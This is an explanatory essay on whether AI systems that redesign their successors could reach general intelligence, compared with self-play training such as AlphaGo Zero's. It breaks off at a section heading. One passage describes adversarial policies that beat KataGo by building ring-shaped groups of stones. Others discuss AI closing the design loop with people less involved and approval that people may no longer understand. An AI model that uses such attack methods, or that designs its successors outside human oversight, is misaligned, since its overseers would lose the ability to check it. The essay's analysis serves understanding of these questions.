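# Whether AI systems that design their successors could reach general intelligence, compared with self-play training

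## Changing the weights and changing the design

Most current AI systems are built around an artificial neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. Training can improve such a system by adjusting the numbers while the formula keeps its form. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned by playing itself millions of times. Changing the design can also improve a system. The design includes the operations in the formula, the way they connect, and the procedure that adjusts the numbers. Human researchers have mostly done this work. If an AI system took it over and designed a better system, which then designed a better one still, the process would be recursive self-improvement. Researchers have argued for decades about whether such a process could take machines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people across the whole range of intellectual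 work, and beyond it.

### What training alters in one small network

Take a network that estimates the monthly rent of a flat from two inputs, the floor area in hundreds of square metres and the number of rooms:

h₁ = max(0, w₁ × area + w₂ × rooms)

h₂ = max(0, w₃ × area + w₄ × rooms)

rent = v₁ × h₁ + v₂ × h₂

The two middle quantities, h₁ and h₂, are the network's hidden units. Each adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The six numbers w₁ to w₄, v₁ and v₂ are the weights, also called parameters. Everything else in the three lines is the architecture, which includes the number of hidden units, the rule about negative sums, and the connections between units.

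Training the network requires data, in this case a list of flats with known rents. Suppose that one flat has 100 square metres and two rooms and rents for 3 (thousand euros), and that the weights start at 0.5, 0.25, −1 and 1 for the w's and 1 and 1 for the v's. Both hidden units then equal 1, the estimate is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1. The usual learning rule, gradient descent, calculates how fast the error would change if each weight rose a little, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, it raises w₂ and w₄ by 0.04 and the other four weights by 0.02. The new estimate is 2.244, and the squared error falls to about 0.57. Training repeats this step over many flats and many passes through the list.

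Only six numbers moved. The architecture, the learning rule, the step size, the error measure and the list of flats are exactly what they were. And some faults lie beyond the reach of those six numbers. No unit in this network adds a constant, so a flat with twice the area and twice the rooms always gets exactly twice the estimate, whatever the weights are. If the rental market doesn't work like that, more training will not help. A designer could cure the fault in a minute by giving each unit a constant term, and training would then have three more numbers to adjust. (The toy exaggerates, of course. A network with billions of weights can take on a vast range of behaviour without any redesign, and how tightly a fixed design binds a system of that size is much harder to say.)

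A system can also have a layer outside the network. A letting agency might wrap the formula in an ordinary program that looks up the floor area from an address and keeps a record of past estimates. A program that gives a model tools, memory and instructions without changing its weights is called a scaffold. Language models rely heavily on scaffolds. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes how current training produces a model with frozen parameters, and how developers then raise its performance in use by adding document retrieval, tools and longer reasoning. A system can therefore get noticeably better after training, with no change to its weights or architecture.

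### Good's machine and the seed AI

Changing the weights and changing the design both have early advocates. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that about sixty programmers might need fifty years to program an adult mind directly. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts that Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead and educating it, hoping that a child's brain held little mechanism and many blank sheets. In present terms, he proposed a modest fixed design that would learn a great deal.

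The mathematician I. J. Good focused on machine design. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

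Good's argument begins with a machine that already outdoes every human designer. He had a separate idea about how to build that machine, which was that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Taken strictly, Good was describing what happens after general intelligence. Using his argument to explain how AI gets to general intelligence requires another premise, that a system well short of human ability overall can still be good enough at designing AI to start the process. That premise may be true, but Good's reasoning does not supply it. His definition of the machine also compares it with any single person, but the designers it would have to replace work in large organisations.

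It also doesn't follow that improvement continues without limit. Hall writes that if people can build a machine that equals them, that machine can build another equal, but logic doesn't guarantee that either can build something better. Chimpanzees are intelligent but will never create a chimpanzee-level AI, and humans might be below some threshold of their own. Sceptics called the belief in unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", and their evidence was decades of learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled.

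Hall ended up closer to the other side, seeing no upper limit on what the scientific community can learn over time, even if each scientist has one. Hall also argued that whoever can build a human-level machine can build something that works like a community of scientists. This seems a fair answer to the chimpanzee example, though it leaves open how fast progress would be. Scientific communities run experiments, and Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to wait for the results.

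*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) supplied terms for the intermediate stages that Good had skipped. It uses "seed AI" for an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, and it distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an improver of roughly constant ability works on a growing stock of material. Human culture is an example, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire while the brains that acquire it stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, gains in the material also raise the improver's ability. The learning rule in the rent network is a constant improver, since it works the same way at every step. A system that could find itself a better learning rule would have begun to move from weak to strong self-improvement.

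Yudkowsky did not expect a system to cross the threshold quickly or automatically. At first, programmers do nearly all of the improving, and the system applies a limited set of routines until there is nothing left to apply them to, like an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they compute). Later, the system may see many possible improvements, most of them small, while only the programmers' changes open up new regions of design. The system reaches the threshold when its own changes do that too. Yudkowsky's "ladder question" is whether climbing one rung reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next. The paper does not estimate where the threshold lies, and it treats recursive self-improvement as a result of having a fairly intelligent core, rather than an easy way to get one. The paper is an early statement and should be given limited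 weight, since Yudkowsky (2006) noted in a mailing-list message that many of the opinions behind it had changed.

### AI 1.0, AI 2.0 and three claims

In this section, AI 1.0 is the designing system and AI 2.0 is a successor that differs from it in more than its weights. One turn of the redesign loop goes roughly as follows. AI 1.0 proposes a change to the architecture, the learning rule or some other part of the design, and writes the code for it. The new system is then trained, because a new design starts with no useful weights or only some of the old ones. An evaluator, which is whatever scores the candidates, compares the trained system with AI 1.0. If the score is good enough, AI 2.0 takes over as designer. Each turn therefore includes ordinary training and can take a whole training run, while a step of gradient descent takes a fraction of a second.

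Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tried a miniature version of this as an ordinary user. Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its current environment, with little detail on how to proceed. The system did all the work alone. It trained a small model and, when asked to improve it, tested various changes, apparently with some success. The model was far less capable than the system that built it, as one would expect given the computing power available.

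That little test helps to pull apart three claims that often travel together under the name of recursive self-improvement:

- AI helps to build the next AI.
- AI designs the next AI alone.
- Each successor is a better designer than the last.

Few people dispute that AI helps develop AI. Genewein and colleagues count automated searches for network designs, automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design as weak improvement loops that already run. But the amount of help varies widely, and even a tool that saves its users an hour a day is enough to make the claim true.

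The word "alone" needs defining, as Conitzer's working group soon found at a 2026 meeting on AI safety. It is unclear whether an AI system designs its successor alone if people keep supplying hardware or approve each proposed step. Approval might mean little if the people who give it no longer understand what they are approving. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* summarises a continuum used by the AI company Anthropic. It begins with people writing all the code, passes through coding assistants and agents that delegate to other agents, and ends in "closing the loop", where agents design and train their successors. According to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks it most likely that AI-aided engineering will keep accelerating while people keep control of model research, in which case AI would help a great deal but would not be working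 alone.

An explosion depends on the claim about better designers. Yampolskiy (2015) includes it in the definition of a recursively self-improving system in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, where such a system has to become better at improving itself. A successor could surpass its maker in law, chemistry and chess without being any better at designing AI. Or it could be a better designer but face harder problems, because its predecessors have already solved the easy ones. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the systems keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total.

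None of the stronger claims follows from a weaker one, and either of the last two can be true without the other. Conitzer's small model is a case of autonomy that doesn't produce a better designer. A team of people and AI systems, meanwhile, could become a better designer every year with the people still in it. Weston and Foerster (2025) recommend this approach in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* and expect it to be faster and safer than removing the people.

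Self-play is often grouped with self-rewriting. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* cites AlphaGo Zero as a reason not to find Good's self-rewriting machine far-fetched. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a system can surpass the best human players without studying any human games, but it is much weaker evidence about self-rewriting because it did not change any of its own design.

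### Two recent maps of the ground

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, tell the history as a gradual loosening. For most of it, machine learning meant choosing a model's weights automatically while the architecture, the data, the objective (the score that training tries to raise or lower), the update rule and the code mostly stayed fixed. Researchers are now opening the other parts to learning too. Condensed, their classification of what each kind of method can change looks like this:

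| Kind of method | Weights | Training data | Objective | Architecture | Overall code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Training on the model's own outputs | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Self-play and self-made tasks | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Self-evaluation and self-reward | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Modification of algorithm or architecture | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
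| Recursive self-improvement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

On this reading, self-play changes more than the weights, because the system also makes its own training data. This matters for any comparison with redesign, since much of what is impressive about self-play may come from the data. The methods that change the architecture leave the training data as people chose it. Weston and Foerster describe the effort to have AI improve its own architecture and code as "still in its infancy", and they list full recursive self-improvement as a theoretical vision. A "yes" under architecture in their table means only that something about the architecture can vary, which might be just a choice among a few parts that people picked beforehand.

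Genewein and colleagues classify the loops by what carries improvement from one round to the next, using names borrowed from human evolution. Genetic improvement works through code and blueprints, such as architectures, learning procedures and chip designs. Memetic improvement works through data, broadly defined to include proofs, papers, software tools, stored notes and the text that a model produces after long reasoning. Anything that saves later effort counts, whether a system consults it in use or its successor trains on it. In cooperative improvement, members of a group specialise, which saves resources that the group reinvests in growth and further specialisation. As a human example, they argue that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt to survive, whatever books he owned. They are cautious about cooperative improvement in AI because the gains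 of today's agent groups often come from working in parallel, with little contribution from real specialisation.

The step from AI 1.0 to AI 2.0 is a genetic change. In the DeepMind scheme, a system's design determines how capable it could become with ideal data and computing power, and how efficiently it turns both into ability. The data it actually gets determine how much of that potential it reaches. A redesign might therefore make new abilities possible, or it might deliver the same ability with less computation. Evidence that it saves computation doesn't show that it makes new abilities possible. Some code counts as data in this scheme. A search program that an AI writes for its own use is a data artefact, while an edit to the AI's own code is a genetic change.

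The two papers disagree, at least in terminology, about whether self-play counts as recursive improvement. Weston and Foerster reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can change everything. Genewein and colleagues classify AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess and shogi, as memetic recursive improvement with a fixed "genetic" setup. Genewein and colleagues have a good case, because a better network produces better games to train on, so each round improves the means of making the next. But this kind of recursion works through data, and by itself it gives no reason to expect that a system could find a better design.

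### Three questions for every loop

"Self-improvement" covers so much that it helps to ask the same questions about each system described as self-improving. What can the loop change? What did people fix in advance? What stops the loop?

In the rent network, training can change six numbers, while people fixed the formula, the learning rule, the error measure and the list of flats. Progress stops when no small change in the weights lowers the error. If rents do not double when flats double in size, the estimates will still be wrong at that point. Larger systems have less obvious stopping points. Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as one of the most plausible, because a loop can stall or degenerate if nobody has a way of scoring candidates that keeps pace with their improvement. Good's machine could change anything about its successors, with nothing fixed by people, and Good named nothing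 that would stop it.

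## How self-play improves a system without redesigning it

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known program that became far stronger while its design stayed the same. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to play Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 after first learning to imitate the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero learned without those moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that this approach is attractive because human knowledge on some problems is too expensive, unreliable or unavailable.

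### One turn of the loop

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program with two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a board position, s, and gives two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, p, for playing at each of the 361 points on the board or passing. The other is a number, v, between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player about to move will win. A new network has random weights, so both outputs are arbitrary at first.

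The search uses those outputs to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation is an imagined line of play that continues until it comes to a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search works the result into a running average for every move along the line. At each point on the way, the search takes the move with the highest total of Q + U. Q is the move's average value so far, and U is a bonus that spreads the search around:

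U = k × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. A move with a high probability gets early visits, but its bonus shrinks with each visit, and the search turns to other moves if the positions that follow look bad. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, π. This list is usually much better than p because it includes what the search found several moves ahead.

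AlphaGo Zero then picks a move from π, does the same for the other side, and plays on until both sides pass, one resigns or the game reaches a limit of 722 moves. The rules decide the winner. Every position in the game now becomes a training example with two targets, the search result π and the outcome z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The learning rule is gradient descent, as in the rent network, on this loss:

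l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

θ stands for all the network's weights, and (z − v)² is the squared gap between the actual and predicted outcomes. πᵀ log p is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities in p, each multiplied by the search's probability for the same move. With the minus sign in front, this term is smallest when p equals π. ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c is a small constant (0.0001), so the last term discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from merely memorising its examples.

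Suppose a position offers only three moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with v at 0.2. The search visits them 320, 1,120 and 160 times, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the player goes on to win. The outcome term is then 0.64 and the move term about 1.14. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, and v to 0.4, the two terms fall to 0.36 and 0.93. Without any search, the network now gives probabilities closer to those that took 1,600 simulations to produce, and the next search starts from the updated network.

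In AlphaGo Zero, a new set of weights also had to pass a test before it could generate games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

### How much of the strength came from the design

AlphaGo Zero's first training run started from random play and lasted about three days. The system played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under match conditions, using 4 of Google's AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

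DeepMind then started again from random weights with a network about twice as deep, and trained it for about 40 days and 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same architecture and learning rule but had also trained on human games.

Silver and colleagues ran two comparisons that help separate the effect of the data from that of the design. In one, they kept the architecture and trained the same kind of network to imitate human moves from an online Go server. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did (54% correct against 49%), but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. With the same design, self-play data therefore produced a much stronger player than human data did.

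In the other comparison, the researchers kept the data the same and changed the architecture. AlphaGo Lee had one network for choosing moves and another for evaluating positions, both made of ordinary convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over the board. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both, built from residual blocks, which make deep networks easier to train by adding their result to their input instead of replacing it. The researchers trained four networks, one for each combination of these choices, on the same 2 million self-play games and used the same search with each.

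The results are in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. Residual blocks added over 600 points, and merging the two networks added around 600 more. Under the usual Elo formula, a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games, and a 1,200-point lead means winning all but about one in a thousand.

People made both of those changes, and self-play could not have made either, because it only adjusts the weights of whatever network it has. The better architecture adds 1,200 points only when it has good games to learn from, so subtracting them from AlphaGo Zero's rating would not show how much self-play contributed. The games in this test also came from a network of the winning design, which may have favoured it. Still, 1,200 points is large compared with the 1,446 points by which the 40-day AlphaGo Zero finished above AlphaGo Lee. The search,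 which people also designed, made an even bigger difference. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with the search, and the network alone had 3,055.

People therefore fixed a good deal before the first game:

- the complete rules, including the legal moves and a scoring method
- the encoding of the board as 17 grids, which show the last eight positions and whose turn it is
- the fact that Go is the same game when the board is rotated or reflected, which turns one training position into eight
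- the architecture of the network
- the tree search
- the loss and the learning rule, with a schedule for shrinking its steps as training went on

A separate optimisation program helped tune AlphaGo Zero's design by choosing some of its search settings, such as how widely to explore.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero took off the list

Some of these inputs proved unnecessary. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its program, AlphaZero, does not use rotations and reflections, because chess and shogi lack those symmetries. It also has no 55% test and updates one network continually. The search settings are the same for every game, except that the program scales some random noise to the typical number of legal moves.

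AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 champion chess program, after four hours of training, and lost none of their 100 match games. It searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It lost eight of 100 games to the champion shogi program, Elmo, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go. The Go result doesn't prove that AlphaGo Zero gained nothing from using the board's symmetries, because AlphaZero trained on 21 million games and the three-day AlphaGo Zero on only 4.9 million.

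*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and learning from rewards, calls it surprising that one architecture could play chess, shogi and Go, and describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero was general only in a narrow sense, because DeepMind trained a separate set of weights for each game, and people wrote the rules and the encoding each time. The chess encoding used 119 grids, including some for castling rights and for counting moves towards a draw. But not every human choice was critical. When the researchers replaced their encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final strength was almost identical.

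The rules were the hardest to remove, because the search needs them to work out what the board would look like after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced them inside the search with three learned functions. The first turns the recent board positions into an internal state, an array of numbers. The second takes an internal state and an imagined move, and calculates the next state and any immediate reward. The third calculates move probabilities and a value from a state. The search runs much as before, but steps through these internal states instead of real positions.

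During training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead along a sequence of moves from an actual game. Gradient descent then brings its predictions closer to the search results and outcomes that followed. The internal state does not have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

After a million training steps, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record on a set of 57 Atari games. Its learned model was less reliable on the Atari games, where extra search helped only up to about 100 simulations a move. In Go, MuZero continued to benefit from searches far longer than any used in its training.

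MuZero still depends on the rules, because the environment supplies the legal moves in the actual position and the result at the end of the game. People also continued to make design changes, such as lengthening the chess input from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

Even so, MuZero learns as weights what AlphaZero received as code, which is a real extension of what training can change. The division into three functions that made this possible was a human idea. Each move from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero to MuZero was a redesign like the step from AI 1.0 to AI 2.0, except that researchers at DeepMind did the work of AI 1.0. (Researchers have since automated some of that work too, including the search for better learning rules.)

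### Conditions that favour the loop

Board games suit self-play unusually well because the rules determine exactly who won, however strong the players become, and no move can produce a false result. Games also require only computation, and AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours.

Self-play also gives a program an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so the outcomes stay informative from the first random games to the last. A beginner who faced only champions would lose every game, so the outcome z would be −1 whatever the beginner tried and would not show which moves were better. AlphaGo Zero's progress was smooth, without the oscillation or loss of old skills that earlier research had suggested might occur in such training.

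Few real problems offer all of this. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side has hidden information. That excludes poker, because players can't see each other's cards. In Go, DeepMind ended one training run after three days and another after forty because people had set those lengths. If training continued, the system would eventually have nothing left to learn, since it couldn't improve once it played perfectly.

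### Blind spots in superhuman programs

In self-play, the opponent keeps pace with the player but also shares its mistakes. If neither copy ever enters a certain kind of position, the program learns nothing about it, and millions more games may not help.

*Adversarial policies* are players trained only to beat one particular opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes one trained against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play. The adversary won by creating ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. Searching further ahead gave KataGo little protection, and the attack could still beat it when it used up to 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without computer help.

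KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired versions. An adapted adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024 KataGo's developer also added positions from that adversary, and the researchers trained another, which built a larger, oblong ring. This new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo used 65,536 search visits per move. Both win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the repairs partly worked.

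This failure came from gaps in the games played, not from a bad evaluator. The rules correctly scored every one of KataGo's losses, but even an exact evaluator can score only the games that get played, and a high rating against ordinary opponents doesn't rule out a weakness that never came up in self-play. People outside the self-play loop had to find the weakness and supply the missing positions.

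### Language models that set their own problems

The rules of Go supply both the problems and a way to check the solutions. A language model that trains on its own needs another source for both, and researchers tried several in systems published in 2025.

In Absolute Zero, a single model both sets the problems and solves them. Given a short Python program, it may have to predict the output or find an input that produces a certain output. It may also have to reconstruct a program from examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers by running the code, which is almost as exact as scoring a game. The model is rewarded for setting a problem only if it can solve that problem some of the time, and harder problems earn more. This keeps the difficulty suitable, as a well-matched opponent does in Go. A coding model with seven billion weights gained about 10 points on average across tests of coding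 and mathematics, without any human-written problems in this stage of its training.

R-Zero uses two copies of one model, a "Challenger" that writes mathematics questions and a "Solver" that answers them. The system treats the Solver's most frequent answer over several attempts as correct, with no interpreter to check it. A model with four billion weights trained this way gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions became harder, the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. The Solver was therefore learning from a growing share of wrong answers, a problem AlphaGo Zero did not have, and this could make its performance level off or decline.

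SPIRAL went back to games, including tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of poker, in the hope that the skill would carry over to other subjects. The game's rules determine the winner, so the check is exact again. The skill did carry over to some extent, since training on the poker game alone improved a four-billion-weight model's results on mathematics and general reasoning tests by a little over 8%.

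The transfer from poker to mathematics is notable because AlphaGo Zero's skill was limited to Go. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, while all these language models had trained on huge amounts of human text before self-play. Self-play may partly have drawn out abilities they already had.

In research up to 2026, self-play has fairly consistently improved models more when the check on their output was more reliable. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, lead to the most improvement, and a model's unaided judgment of its own work leads to the least. Loops with a weak check tend to reinforce their own errors or produce less and less varied material. The loops in Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPIRAL change only the model's weights and training data, not its architecture.

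### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Two days after DeepMind's announcement, Yudkowsky (2017) cited the program in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* as evidence for his side of an old disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI system suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else's. As Yudkowsky recalled, Hanson thought "architecture" mattered less than accumulated knowledge and the many special-purpose parts that an economy of companies would supply. Both take time to build up, so they should slow any one system or laboratory.

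AlphaGo Zero seemed to contradict this. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, yet DeepMind's program improved when its makers discarded it. The program was also simpler than its predecessors and came from a single laboratory, without a market of component suppliers. Yudkowsky stressed that computer Go had gone from never having threatened a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years. He attributed this to a better and simpler architecture, and argued that rapid jumps therefore don't even require self-improvement.

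Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms, that beat people at particular tasks. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more to follow. But most practical problems require complicated combinations of tools, and the main difficulty in such systems is managing the detail. On this view, the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain. Hanson accepted that neither position was easy to disprove.

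Yudkowsky's evidence supports the point about human knowledge well, at least for problems with an exact evaluator and unlimited practice, but it is weaker on breadth. He granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI, but thought AlphaGo should not have appeared if progress had to be slow and specialised.

Broader systems arrived later. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat many specialised methods using a simple, standard architecture and a great deal of computation. Their success is closer to the evidence Hanson had asked for, and it supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity. But it also supports Hanson's view on the value of accumulated knowledge, because the models learned from a huge amount of human writing.

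The two were arguing about how much a good architecture helps. DeepMind's 1,200 Elo points suggest that it can help a lot, but they don't show whether an AI system could have designed it.

### Is self-play already recursive self-improvement?

Genewein and colleagues' reason for calling AlphaZero recursive also applies to AlphaGo Zero, because the search that supplies its training targets gets stronger as the network does. In Yudkowsky's 2002 terms, this is more than weak self-improvement.

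But self-play improves only part of the system that does the improving. The learning rule, architecture and search method stay the same throughout training, except that the learning rule's step size is cut on a schedule that people wrote in advance. Whether to call such a loop "recursive" is partly a matter of definition, but it fairly plainly couldn't build its own successor. AlphaGo Zero outputs only probabilities for Go moves and estimates of who will win, so it can't propose a different network, however many games it plays. Yudkowsky didn't treat AlphaGo Zero as a case of self-improvement in 2017 either, and his argument about speed depended on its not being one.

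A language model differs because it can write code, and code can describe a new architecture. Practice on programming problems might make it better at writing such code. But Absolute Zero's interpreter checks answers to small programming puzzles, and a better score on those doesn't show that the model can design a better language model. Somebody would have to train the new design to find out whether it is better.

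DeepMind came closest to linking one generation to the next when it tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings. Before the 40-day run, the researchers tuned these settings again, using the network from the three-day run. Another program tried out the settings on that network, so AlphaGo Zero made a small contribution to its successor's design.

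## What would count as a new architecture, and how to test it

When DeepMind retuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for the 40-day run, it changed the program's design, but few people would call the result a new architecture. Replacing plain convolutional layers with residual blocks was a bigger change, and replacing the game's rules with a learned model in MuZero was bigger still. A laboratory that announces an architecture designed by AI could mean any of these. Its claim is easier to judge if we know how fundamental the change is and what tests a new design would have to pass.

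### From a setting to a new kind of system

The transformer is the source of most of the examples here, because nearly all large language models use it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for translation. Its main operation is attention, which lets the calculation for one word draw on the other words in the text. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key to get a score for each pair, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the values:

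Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. Softmax converts scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after the division by √d, the first gets a share of 0.79 and the other two just over 0.1 each.

From shallow to deep, changes to a design like this fall roughly into five groups:

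1. A setting is a number or option that leaves the parts as they are. With a fixed amount of computation, for example, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more.
2. A rearrangement puts known blocks in a different order or combination. The original transformer normalised (rescaled) its numbers after each block, and later versions usually do it before, which makes training more effective.
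3. A new operation changes what a block calculates. Softpick, a variant of softmax, subtracts an equal share from each word and replaces negative results with zero. In the example above, the shares become 0.45, 0 and 0, so two of the words drop out completely.
4. A new learning rule changes how experience alters the weights. Adam, the usual rule for transformers, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and adjusts its step accordingly, while plain gradient descent uses one step size for all of them.
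5. A new kind of system changes which parts there are and what they do for each other. In AlphaGo Zero, the network guides a tree search and the search produces the network's training targets.

The order is rough. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. They can have an ordinary transformer inside, yet people train and use them quite differently from earlier language models.

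How deep a change goes is also a poor guide to its value. Around 2022, developers learned to divide their computation more evenly between network size and training text. This changed only a setting, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2023 budgets it helped as much as having 3.7 times the computation. In the paper's small-scale experiments, the choice of learning rule, a deeper change, helped less than doubling the computation would.

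Automated tools differ in how fundamentally they can change an architecture. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that can make four basic edits: change a value, swap one module for another, insert or delete a module, or build a composite module from existing ones. Because the modules come from code that people have already written, even the most ambitious edit rearranges existing parts, although it may introduce an operation that is new to the particular network.

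### Three tests, tried first on the transformer

To count as a new architecture found by a machine, a design should pass three tests:

- Search space: the set of designs that people gave the system could not already express it.
- Recombination: it is more than a new combination of published parts.
- Scale: its advantage survives in large models.

The search-space test separates designing an architecture from choosing one. If people list 120 networks and a program picks the best, the program has done useful work, but people designed the winning network. The test is less helpful when a system can write any code, because a general programming language can express every architecture and so, read literally, the test could never be passed. It makes more sense to compare such a system's architectures with the template and parts that people supplied, but the system can get beyond those quite easily.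 Recombination and scale are therefore more demanding tests for ASI-ARCH, in which language models write new architectures as code.

People found the transformer without searching a formally defined space, so a rough test of whether it was new is whether an existing search space could already represent it. A later project, the Evolved Transformer, used automated search to improve on the transformer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project generalised an existing search space, NASNet, and extended it so that it could represent the transformer. The transformer therefore passes the test, at least against NASNet. The project also put the original transformer into the search's starting population, so it could not show whether a program would have found the transformer unaided.

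Designs that recombine known parts are harder to classify. The transformer, introduced in "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017), took its overall layout, residual connections, normalisation and learning rule from earlier work. Attention was already common in translation systems, and other researchers had used self-attention, in which the words of one text attend to each other. The attention formula was also known, except for the division by √d, where d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The new parts included multi-head attention, which runs several smaller attention operations side by side. Another was a pattern of sine and cosine waves that marks each word's position, though learned position markers worked almost equally well.

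Most translation systems with attention also used recurrence, in which a network reads a text one word after another and carries a summary forward. The transformer's boldest step was to drop recurrence, and it has no convolution either. A recurrent layer needs a thousand consecutive steps for a thousand words, while a self-attention layer connects any two positions directly and can process all of them at once, so training can run in parallel.

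A combination should pass the recombination test if it has a useful property that earlier combinations lacked. The transformer meets this standard because it combines parallel training with direct connections, but it would fail a test that required every part to be new. The same standard should apply to architectures designed by AI systems. Yoshimura and colleagues warn that language models' proposals lean towards familiar patterns from their training data. This is a good reason to check where an idea came from, though human designers also draw on the literature.

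The 2017 results on scale were only promising. On English to German, the large transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. That was over 2 points above the best previous system. The smaller transformer beat a leading convolutional network by 2 points with about a third of the computation. Vaswani and colleagues used about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train their largest model. By 2023, a typical notable model used several hundred times as much, on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues follow, and the largest models used far more. The transformer was still the standard choice. It clearly passes the scale test, but nobody could have known that from the original paper. It might also take years to establish that a machine-made design fully passes.

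### 10,469 experiments from one menu

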